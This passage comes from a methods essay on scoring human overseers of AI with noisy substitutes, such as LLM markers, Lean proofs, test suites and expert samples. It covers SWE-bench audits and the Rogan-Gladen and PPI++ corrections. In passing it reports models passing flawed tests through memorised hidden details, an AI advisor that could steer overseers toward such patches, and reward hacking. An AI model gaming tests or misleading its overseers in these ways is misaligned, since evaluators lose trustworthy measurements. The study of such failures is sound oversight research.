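*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) uses the graded response model to combine several language-model markers into one score. It weights each marker roughly in proportion to the square of its discrimination and shrinks the influence of uninformative markers towards zero. In the example with the language models that favour style, the expert would count for about a tenth as much as each of the other markers.

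This did not happen on three existing benchmarks. Ahn found that each marker's discrimination tracked how well it agreed with people, and that the combined scores did slightly better than the alternatives. The table gives rank correlations with human scores for a panel of five markers, using either all the items or random sets of 50.

| | Average rating | Dawid-Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, all 1,600 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
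| Summaries, 50 | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.550 |
| Dialogue, all 360 | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.705 |
| Dialogue, 50 | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.696 |
| Translations, all 19,725 | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.426 |
| Translations, 50 | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.409 |

AGORA's advantage over Dawid and Skene's model is clearest with few items, because on a five-point scale their model needs 25 error rates for each marker and AGORA needs only five parameters. In 60 further random panels with 50 items each, AGORA beat Dawid-Skene in 98% of panels for summaries and in all of them for dialogue.

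Weighting helped most when markers differed widely in how much they agreed with the rest. When Ahn added markers that gave random ratings, AGORA remained accurate while the other methods became less so. But random markers are easy to identify because they agree with nobody, and markers that share a bias are harder to identify because they agree with each other. Rank correlations also can't show where on the scale answers become correct, so an experimenter would still need an anchor to calculate accuracy.

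### Answers that are good in one way and bad in another

Even an unbiased panel may be rating more than one thing. Cong and colleagues' Rasch model gives each summary a single quality score, though markers rated the summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The model doesn't fit a fluent summary that misstates the article, because a single score can't predict both a high rating for fluency and a low one for consistency.

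They measured the misfit by the average gap between the actual ratings and those the model implied, and called a rating task hard for a panel if the gap was above that panel's median. Rating consistency was hard for language models in 75% of summaries and for people in 51%. Rating coherence was hard for language models in 35% and for people in 57%. Across all 6,400 combinations of summary and dimension, the gaps for people and language models correlated at only 0.15.

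Noise may partly explain that weak correlation, since each gap for people is averaged from only eight ratings. Cong and colleagues also caution that a large gap can come from disagreement between raters as well as from a flaw in the model. Still, language models' ratings departed most from a single scale on consistency, the dimension closest to correctness.

When markers give one overall rating, they combine the dimensions of quality themselves, and partial credit can then reward a fluent mistake. Suppose markers give terse correct answers an average of 3.5, terse wrong ones 1.5, fluent correct ones 4.5 and fluent wrong ones 3.8. Unaided overseers write tersely and are right 70% of the time, so they average 0.7 × 3.5 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 2.9. Assisted overseers write fluently and are right 60% of the time, so they average 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 3.8 = 4.2. A latent trait model would preserve this ranking,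 and no cutoff on the scale could reverse it, because fluent wrong answers score higher than terse correct ones.

Researchers can fit a separate trait to each dimension, as Choi and colleagues and Ahn do. In the example, the unaided overseers could then rank higher on the trait for correctness, but only if markers can rate correctness without letting fluency influence them.

### Rankings with two score levels and with more

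An experimenter may not need exact accuracies if the scores rank overseers correctly. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, worked out when a correct ranking is possible without gold labels. They were ranking AI models, but the same mathematics applies to overseers.

With two score levels, a single marker is enough to rank overseers by accuracy if the marker has the same error rates for every overseer and is more likely to accept correct answers than wrong ones. The share of an overseer's answers that the marker accepts then rises steadily with the overseer's accuracy. The accuracies remain unknown, because many combinations of accuracy and error rates produce the same share. Vossler and colleagues also prove a version of this result for markers who may favor their own answers, which requires at least two markers and four candidates.

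With three or more levels, the guarantee fails even with unlimited data. Suppose a marker scores 100 answers from each of two overseers as 1, 2 or 3.

| | Scores of 1 | Scores of 2 | Scores of 3 | Average if the marker is perfect | Average if the marker is harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 20 | 60 | 20 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| Overseer B | 40 | 12 | 48 | 2.08 | 2.12 |

If the marker never errs, B is better. But suppose the marker is harsh and gives a 1 to a quarter of the answers that deserve a 2. Then 80 of overseer A's answers deserved a 2, but only 60 got one, and the other 20 are all of A's scores of 1. Only 16 of overseer B's answers deserved a 2, so the harshness lowered far fewer of B's scores, and A is better. We can't tell from the scores alone which kind of marker gave them.

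Vossler and colleagues prove this for a researcher who knows only how often each marker gives each score. Models such as Dawid and Skene's or the graded response model also use the scores that several markers give to the same answer, and can identify the markers' error rates if their errors are independent. The theorem also doesn't rule out ranking overseers whose scores differ clearly. If one gets almost all 3s and another almost all 1s, no plausible marker would reverse their order.

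Vossler and colleagues estimate rankings under a range of assumptions about the markers, to allow for what the data can't determine. They compared 19 language models on competition-level mathematics problems with three score levels, using the scores markers gave when they could see reference solutions as the truth. Intervals that should have contained a model's true rank 95% of the time did so only 56% of the time when the researchers assumed equal error rates for all models. Relaxing that assumption raised the figure to 72%, and relaxing it much further raised it to 90%. On GPQA, where answers were right or wrong, the figure was 85% without any relaxation. The method ranked models better than simple averages did on GPQA (a correlation of 0.82 against 0.72), but slightly worse on MMLU-Pro (0.82 against 0.83).

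Asking markers for a simple verdict of correct or incorrect does not guarantee a correct ranking of overseers, even though two levels allow a ranking and three may not. The two-level guarantee requires a marker's error rates to be the same for every overseer, and they differ between overseers when the verdict comes from a cut through a continuous scale. Suppose again that raters' errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the cut is at 0. An overseer whose answers have an average quality of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 is right 69% of the time, and a rater accepts 67% of those answers. An overseer with an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 is right 73% of the time, but the same rater accepts only 66% of the answers because more of them are borderline.

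## How well do these substitutes work for proofs and code?

A computer can check some answers that experts would take days to read. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI model writes a theorem and its proof as code, and the assistant accepts the proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. A test suite checks ordinary software by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones.

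Lean and test suites both check something narrower than correctness. Lean checks that a formal statement follows from its definitions, but someone still has to judge whether the statement means the same as the original question. A test suite checks how a program behaves on the tests, but the specification usually covers many more cases. Both methods therefore still require a judgment of equivalence, though a smaller one than comparing two whole answers.

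### From the question to a formal statement

Translating a question into Lean can change its meaning. If a formal statement declares its variables as natural numbers, Lean computes 2 − 3 as 0, so a claim about subtraction can become a different claim. A statement can also be vacuous. A theorem about whole numbers that are both even and odd is true whatever it concludes, because no such numbers exist, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

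Such mistakes occur in practice. Researchers test AI systems that write formal proofs on miniF2F, a set of roughly olympiad-level math problems. Reservoir, a directory of Lean packages, lists a version of miniF2F with corrections to the formal statements. Reservoir's entry for another project describes instructions for AI reviewers to look for wrong formalizations and vacuous statements.

The risk is greater when a model writes both the statement and the proof, because the model is more likely to prove a misstatement that is easier to prove than the original. Suppose 5% of a model's formal statements are unfaithful, and the model proves 90% of those but only 30% of the faithful ones. Out of 1,000 statements, Lean accepts proofs of 45 unfaithful ones and 285 faithful ones, so about 14% of the accepted proofs are for unfaithful statements.

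Comparing statements is still much less work than reading proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, came with a Lean proof of every result. The results took up 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. A reader who trusts Lean can skip the arguments and compare only the formal statements, and the definitions they use, with the ten problems.

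### Final answers, marking schemes and first errors

When a proof has no Lean version, a marker has to read it. The experimenter can have the marker check only the final answer, award points under a marking scheme, or find the first error.

Suppose a question asks for the smallest value of x + 1/x when x is positive. A solver tries ½, 1 and 2, gets 2.5, 2 and 2.5, and concludes that the answer is 2. The answer is right, but testing three values of x doesn't rule out a smaller result for some other x. A valid proof would show that x + 1/x − 2 = (x − 1)²/x, which is never negative. A marker who checks only the final answer accepts both solutions. Under a marking scheme, the first solution might get 1 point out of 7. A marker looking for the first error would point to the step from three values to all values.

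Final answers are easy to mark. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-Bench, a set of tests modeled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils. For problems with short answers, the paper's language-model marker accepted 517 of the 525 answers that people had marked correct and rejected 274 of the 275 they had marked wrong, which gives it a Youden index of 0.98.

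But a correct final answer is weak evidence of a valid proof. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had experts check the reasoning in solutions with correct final answers. Three models had similar final-answer accuracy, but also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. If the overseer's task is to accept or reject such proofs, scoring against the final answer counts every invalid proof the overseer rejects as a mistake and gives full marks to an overseer who accepts everything.

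A marking scheme can give partial credit for a proof. Luong and colleagues' simplified scheme gives 7 points for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for some relevant results and 0 for nothing useful, though their human experts could give any whole number from 0 to 7. Luong and colleagues also published 1,000 graded proofs, split roughly equally between scores of 7, 4 to 6, 1 to 3, and 0.

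An experimenter has to choose a pass mark to say how many of these proofs are correct. About a quarter are correct if the pass mark is 7, and about half if it is 4. An overseer who accepts exactly the proofs that earned at least 4 points is 100% accurate if the pass mark is 4, but only about 75% accurate if it is 7. Markers will also disagree most about proofs near the pass mark, as with any graded scale.

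Asking the overseer for the first error makes a rejection easier to check, because a second expert can look at one step instead of the whole proof. It also shows whether the overseer had a good reason. Suppose an overseer rejects 70 of 100 invalid proofs, but names a real error in only 50 of them and objects to a sound step in the other 20. Scoring the verdicts alone gives a specificity of 0.70, while counting only the rejections that name a real error gives 0.50. The difference matters because an overseer who objects to sound steps will reject valid proofs too.

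Scoring overseers on whether they find a proof's first error again requires someone to judge whether two answers are equivalent. Two people may describe the same gap but place it at different lines, or disagree about whether an early omission is an error. Dekoninck and colleagues wrote guidelines on which omissions a correct proof may contain. Their judges could comment on single sentences, but the label for each proof is only correct or incorrect. An experimenter who plants an error in a valid proof, as McAleese and colleagues did with bugs in code, at least knows where that error is.

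### How accurate are people and models at marking proofs?

The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. The 13 judges had competed in the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it, and they labeled 43% of the proofs correct. About a tenth of the proofs had two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. Dekoninck and colleagues infer that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time, since 0.95² + 0.05² is roughly 0.904.

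That calculation assumes that judges err independently and that both kinds of error are equally common. The second assumption is doubtful, because Dekoninck and colleagues report that most disagreements came from errors that a judge had overlooked. Suppose that all of them did, and that judges never reject a valid proof. Let w be the share of proofs that are invalid and m the probability that a judge misses the error. Then

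- two judges disagree on a share 2wm(1 − m) = 0.096 of proofs,
- one judge labels a share w(1 − m) = 0.57 of them incorrect.

Dividing the first equation by twice the second gives m = 0.084, and then w = 0.62. Only 38% of the proofs are valid. About one in eight of the proofs labeled correct is invalid, so an overseer who never erred would appear to reject 12% of valid proofs when scored against these labels. If the judges tend to overlook the same subtle errors, even more of the labels are wrong.

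Some language models agree with the judges about as often as the judges agree with each other. On 292 of the proofs, GPT-5 matched the human label 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% when Dekoninck and colleagues took the majority verdict of five attempts. If the labels are 95% accurate and errors are independent, the agreement formula implies that a single GPT-5 verdict would be right about 94% of the time. Older models were much worse. GPT-4.1 agreed with 61.4% of labels, less than the 64% a marker would get by rejecting every proof.

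However, the errors may not be independent. After several hundred proofs, the judges began to see a summary by o4-mini that listed possible gaps. Dekoninck and colleagues found no significant change in how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's verdicts. This check could miss a small shared bias, which would matter most in an experiment where o4-mini also helped the overseers.

Three of the four models tested on each other's proofs were worst at judging their own. For o3, accuracy was 76.9% on its own proofs and 85% to 88% on the other models'. Experimenters should therefore avoid using the model that wrote a proof to mark the overseer's verdict on it.

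Giving the markers an official solution made little difference; GPT-5's accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.0%. When the answer is short, a marker can simply compare it with the reference. But a valid proof can take a different route from the official one, and an error can be in any line, so the marker still has to follow the whole argument.

Giving a proof points is harder than judging whether it is correct. On Luong and colleagues' 1,000 graded proofs, the most accurate model, o3, chose the right one of four bands 54.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. o3 had no official solution or marking guidelines. A marker based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had both, looks far better. Its average scores for different AI systems correlated with human averages at 0.96 on a basic problem set and 0.93 on an advanced one. Across 170 of the researchers' internal systems, the correlation was 0.87.

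Luong and colleagues explain that averaging over 30 problems smooths out errors on single proofs. Suppose a marker's errors on single proofs are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.5 points out of 7, while the systems' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.7. The error in an average of 30 marks then has a standard deviation of 1.5/√30 = 0.27, and the correlation between the marker's averages and the true averages is 0.7/√(0.7² + 0.27²) = 0.93. Such a marker can rank AI systems well. But an overseer accepts or rejects one proof at a time, so the marker needs to be accurate on single proofs. The correlation would also stay the same if the marker gave every proof one point too many.

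Markers may look worse on the four bands than they would on a yes-or-no score. The Gemini marker most often confused the two lowest bands, and any sensible pass mark would fail both. Luong and colleagues also found more serious faults. The marker sometimes missed high-level errors in logic and was too harsh on unusual but correct solutions.

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) used the same marker to test a method for solving olympiad problems, but warns that the marker can be less accurate on proofs by AI systems. The researchers also had medalists and mathematicians grade one full run for each of two models. They suggest that a gap between human and automatic marks may be a sign of reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure.

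Fewer people are qualified to grade research-level proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents a model's attempts at ten problems set by specialists, and acknowledges that the attempts are hard to verify without expert review.

### What did Lean settle about OpenAI's manuscripts?

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They belong to 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, which leaves about 58% that Lean did not check. A Lean proof shows that the formal statement is true, but not that it faithfully expresses the original claim or that the result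 is new or important.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after their release. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI told reporters that an internal audit had found the problems.

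Someone looking for the first error in either of the two dependent manuscripts might have found none, because the mistake was in another document. An experimenter who uses such manuscripts should treat a family of related manuscripts as one item, since a single mistake can make several of them wrong.

The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version.

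A Lean proof may not be the same as the proof in the paper it accompanies. In September 2026, OpenAI published a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version does not correspond to the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

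Suppose an overseer reads a paper like this, finds a gap and rejects the proof. The Lean version shows the theorem is true, so an experimenter who uses it as the gold label will count the rejection as an error, even if the gap is real. The label is appropriate only if the experimenter asked whether the theorem is true, or if someone has checked that the Lean proof follows the written one.

Lean also supplies gold labels only for true theorems, because the absence of a formal proof doesn't show that a theorem is false. If 95% of OpenAI's main results are correct and an experimenter accepts only the 42% with a Lean proof, the sensitivity is 0.42/0.95 = 0.44. In 2025 this rule would often have had a lower sensitivity. Dekoninck and colleagues report that the best formal model they compared solved less than 19% of PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate competition problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro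 wrote valid ordinary proofs for almost 83% of the problems they sampled from it.

The experimenter could instead score overseers only on results with a Lean proof. If the formal statements match the claimed results, "accept" is the right verdict every time, so the experiment can't measure how often overseers accept false results without adding proofs with known errors. OpenAI keeps earlier versions of its manuscripts public, so the experimenter could use the three withdrawn manuscripts and some of the 14 revised ones. That set is small, and three of the manuscripts are in it because of the same sign error.

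### Tests as a reference for code

If a fault affects a share φ of a program's possible inputs, n tests on randomly chosen inputs will all miss it with probability (1 − φ)ⁿ. For a fault that affects 1% of inputs, the probability that 100 such tests all miss it is 37%. Programmers choose their tests deliberately, which makes the tests much better at catching foreseen faults but not unforeseen ones. Tests that miss a fault accept a wrong program. Tests can also reject a correct program by requiring a detail that the specification leaves open.

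Researchers have studied both errors on SWE-bench, a collection of real programming tasks. Each task is a reported problem, called an issue, from an open-source Python project. An AI model gets the issue and the project's code, but not the tests used for scoring, and writes a change, called a patch. The patch counts as correct if it passes the tests that came with the original human fix and breaks nothing that worked before. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, which it named SWE-bench Verified.

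OpenAI later found that many flawed tasks had survived this review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, so they rejected many working patches.
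- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the task description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

One task was to make a diagramming tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned, so a patch that solved the problem with a differently named function failed. In another task, the original fix had dealt with three issues in a mathematics library, and the tests covered all three even though the description mentioned only one.

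OpenAI audited only the 138 tasks that o3 often failed. Tests that reject correct patches are one cause of failure, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to all 500 tasks. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the 500 are flawed. An overseer who accepted a working patch for every task would score 83.6% against the tests if none of the patches for those 82 tasks passed. The best AI models had reached 80.9% when OpenAI published the audit.

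The true share of flawed tasks is probably higher than 16%. Tests that are too weak make a task easier to pass, so an audit that starts from failures will tend to miss them.

Some models pass flawed tests because they were trained on the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. An AI system that has memorized such a detail can steer the overseer it advises towards patches that happen to include it. Tests would then reject fewer of the correct patches that assisted overseers accept, so the tests' error rates would differ between assisted and unassisted groups.

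### The SWE-bench Pro audit

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly flawed. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the full set). Separately, a review of each task by five engineers identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

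Pass rates on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound ones can account for at most 70 of those 80 points, so at least 10 came from broken tasks. Weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, explain only part of this. Engineers considered them the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents' review found them in 4.1%. Sound and weakly tested tasks together make up 75.3% of the set by the engineers' count and 76.7% by the agents'. Both figures are below 80.3%, so models must also have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or with incomplete or misleading descriptions. They may have guessed or remembered the missing requirements.

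An experimenter who knows that 30% of tasks are broken but doesn't know the tests' sensitivity and specificity can't tell whether an overseer's score is too high or too low.

### Would maintainers accept patches that pass?

*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the research organization METR, compared the tests with human review. Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project adopts, reviewed 296 AI patches for three SWE-bench Verified projects without being told who had written each patch. After adjusting for inconsistency among the maintainers, METR found that roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been adopted.

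The adjustment uses 47 human patches that the projects had already adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divides every acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1, which assumes maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, the adjusted score would be (0.34 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.68 + 0.9 − 1) = 41%. The correction also assumes that maintainers are as strict with good AI patches as with human ones. They may have recognized some of the human patches, which were already part of the projects.

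METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found such an error on only one issue (3.7%). This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but 27 issues are so few that the true rate could be as high as 19%, and METR did not choose them at random. Also, a flawed test causes an error only when someone submits a working patch that lacks the hidden detail.

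METR's patches came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and newer models may do better. The models also had only one attempt, while human programmers can usually revise a patch after review.

Scoring patches by tests instead of maintainers' judgments can reverse the result of an experiment on overseers. Suppose 60 of 100 patches pass the tests, and maintainers would accept 30 of those 60 and none of the 40 that fail. An unaided overseer accepts all 60 that pass. An overseer with an AI reviewer spots the problems in 20 of the 30 passing patches that maintainers would reject, and so accepts only 40. Assistance then raises accuracy from 70% to 90% by the maintainers' standard but lowers it from 100% to 80% by the tests.

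Maintainers reject some patches that work, so they are not always the better reference. METR had them give a main reason for each rejection, such as failing to fix the issue, breaking other code or poor code quality. An overseer who accepts working code in a bad style should lose a mark if the question was whether the project should adopt the patch, but not if it was whether the patch fixes the issue. With METR's records, a researcher could count patches that maintainers rejected only for code quality as incorrect for the first question and correct for the second.

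## How much expert checking does it take to correct a substitute score?

METR could estimate how often maintainers reject good patches because it had 47 patches that the projects had already adopted. Most experimenters have no answers whose status is already known, so they have to pay experts to check some. A marker scores every answer, experts check a random sample, and the experimenter uses the marker's mistakes on that sample to correct the overall score.

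In this example, an overseer has 2,200 answers. Experts check a random 200 of them and find 120 correct and 80 incorrect. The marker accepted 108 of the correct answers and 16 of the incorrect ones, so its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.8. It also accepted 62% of the 2,000 unchecked answers. We assume for now that the experts' verdicts are true.

### Two corrections and their intervals

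The Rogan-Gladen estimator uses the two error rates and gives (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 0.60. The denominator, 0.7, is the Youden index J (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Prediction-powered inference doesn't use error rates. It measures how far the marker's score is from the experts' score on the checked answers, and shifts the marker's score on the unchecked answers by that amount:

accuracy = marker's score on unchecked answers + (experts' score on checked answers − marker's score on checked answers).

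The marker accepted 124 of the 200 checked answers, or 62%, and the experts accepted 60%. The estimate is therefore 0.62 + (0.60 − 0.62) = 0.60 again.

The two methods differ in how uncertain their estimates are. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the Rogan-Gladen estimate. Write p for the estimated accuracy, q for the share of unchecked answers that the marker accepts, and Se and Sp for its sensitivity and specificity. With n unchecked answers, and m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers in the checked sample,

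variance = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J².

The three terms in the bracket are here 0.00012 from the limited number of unchecked answers, 0.00032 from the uncertainty about specificity and 0.00027 from the uncertainty about sensitivity. Their sum divided by 0.49 is 0.0014, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.038. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 0.53 to 0.67.

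With small samples this interval can be too narrow, so Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error-rate estimate, and adjust q similarly. They simulated a marker with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 unchecked answers and 200 checked ones. Their intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every accuracy they tried. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained it, except at the few accuracies where the marker's two kinds of error nearly cancel.

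For prediction-powered inference with m checked answers, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give

variance = q(1 − q)/n + [(1 − p)(1 − Sp) + p(1 − Se) − (p − q)²]/m.

This makes the interval 0.60 ± 0.056, compared with ± 0.074 for Rogan-Gladen. A refinement, PPI++, lets the experimenter decide how much weight to give the marker:

accuracy = experts' score on checked answers + λ × (marker's score on unchecked answers − marker's score on checked answers).

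Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 leaves the marker out. The variance here is lowest at λ = 0.65, which narrows the interval to ± 0.050.

The table repeats the calculation for worse and better markers, with the same overseer accuracy (0.60) and sample sizes. Each entry is the half-width of the estimate's 95% interval, in percentage points.

| Sensitivity, specificity | J | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered inference | PPI++ |
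|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.85 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| 0.90, 0.80 | 0.7 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.80, 0.70 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| 0.70, 0.60 | 0.3 | 22.9 | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| 0.60, 0.50 | 0.1 | 71.8 | 9.4 | 6.8 |

An experimenter who ignored the marker and averaged the experts' 200 verdicts would get ± 6.8 points. Rogan-Gladen does worse than that in every row except the top one. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that a marker with equal sensitivity and specificity needs a J of at least 0.71 before Rogan-Gladen can beat the experts' verdicts alone, even with unlimited unchecked answers. PPI++ loses precision more gradually because λ shrinks towards zero as the marker gets worse.

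Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator unless the marker is perfect. PPI++ with the best λ does at least as well as either method. For yes-or-no verdicts, no standard estimator can improve on this version of PPI++ without further information about the answers.

They also tried the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. With 10% of the votes as the checked sample, 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan-Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++. The markers were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. Averaging only the 41 to 49 checked votes would give intervals roughly 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the markers saved no human effort.

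### When to prefer the wider interval

The narrower intervals depend on an assumption that Rogan-Gladen doesn't need. If the marker accepts 64% of the unchecked answers instead of 62%, the estimate rises from 0.60 to 0.629 with Rogan-Gladen, to 0.62 with prediction-powered inference, and to 0.613 with PPI++.

If the experts checked a random sample, the two-point difference is due to chance, and the Rogan-Gladen correction exaggerates it by dividing it by J. But if the unchecked answers came from a more accurate overseer, the difference is real, and only Rogan-Gladen gives the right accuracy, since an overseer with an accuracy of 0.629 would have 64% of its answers accepted.

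Prediction-powered inference therefore requires a checked sample that represents the answers in the study. Rogan-Gladen requires only that the marker's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the checked sample as in the study. If the experts had checked an older collection in which 30% of answers were correct, this marker would have accepted 41% of them. Prediction-powered inference would then subtract the 11-point difference and estimate the overseer's accuracy at 0.51, while Rogan-Gladen would still give 0.60. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the true accuracy was 0.5 and the accuracy in the checked sample ranged from 0.25 to 0.75.

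An experimenter who can draw the checked sample from the study's own answers should do so and use PPI++. In the worked example, 200 checked answers with PPI++ give the same precision as 366 checked without a marker. When the marker is no more capable than the system under test, no correction can reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half, according to a proof by Dorner and colleagues cited in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). This limit may well apply to an oversight experiment if the marker is a similar model to the one that helped the overseer.

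Comparing two groups takes more expert labels than scoring one. If the assisted and unaided groups each have 200 checked answers and an accuracy near 0.6, the interval for the difference is about ± 7 points with PPI++ and ± 10.5 with Rogan-Gladen. Narrowing it to ± 5 with PPI++ takes about 440 checked answers in each group, along with 2,000 unchecked ones. Many experiments with human overseers collect far fewer answers than that, so experts might as well check all of them.

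### Error rates from another overseer

Measuring the marker's error rates once and using them for every group would save a lot of expert time. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the bias this causes. If the marker has sensitivity s₀ and specificity t₀ on the checked answers, but s and t on a new overseer's answers, the Rogan-Gladen estimate for the new overseer is off by

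bias = [p(s − s₀) + (1 − p)(t₀ − t)] / J₀,

where J₀ = s₀ + t₀ − 1. For the earlier example in which AI assistance lowered the marker's specificity from 0.8 to 0.65 and left accuracy at 0.60, the formula gives 0.4 × 0.15 / 0.7 = 0.086, the false gain of nine points. With a J₀ of 0.35 the same change in specificity would have produced a false gain of 17 points.

As with matching, AI assistance could change the error rates by making answers longer or more fluent. A marker is also more likely to overlook a mistake in a long answer. Lee and colleagues acknowledge length and style as threats to their method.

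Ameur and colleagues report an earlier analysis of logs from AI agents that carry out tasks on the web. Three markers recognized 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of the logs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. When the analysts corrected each agent's score using error rates measured on the other agents, the corrected scores were off by anywhere from +10 to −19 points. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they caution that it doesn't show length alone caused the drop. Web agents' logs are very different from people's written answers, so the effect may well be smaller for assisted answers.

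In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), shared error rates reversed the result of a comparison. Two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, and two larger models marked the answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The table gives the estimated difference, Gemma minus Qwen, in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

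| Method | Marker: Mistral Large | Marker: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Using the same error rates to correct both models' scores made the comparison worse than no correction, and the problem was not visible in the intervals. Both markers were much better at marking Qwen's answers (J of 0.38 and 0.53) than Gemma's (0.09 and 0.18). Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but left the intervals too wide to use. PPI++ gave the correct direction of the difference but overstated its size.

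Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and treating a clear difference as a warning against sharing a correction. On MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance. But the shared correction still favored Qwen by 6 to 9 points.

Ameur and colleagues' formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a marker's sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.8 on assisted answers while its specificity rises from 0.8 to 0.9. J is 0.7 in both groups, but an assisted overseer's estimated accuracy is 0.46 when the true accuracy is 0.60. Experimenters should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, because a stricter marker can have the same J as a more lenient one.

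Fiedler shows that PPI++ can share a checked sample between groups without bias only if λ = 1/J, which makes it the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

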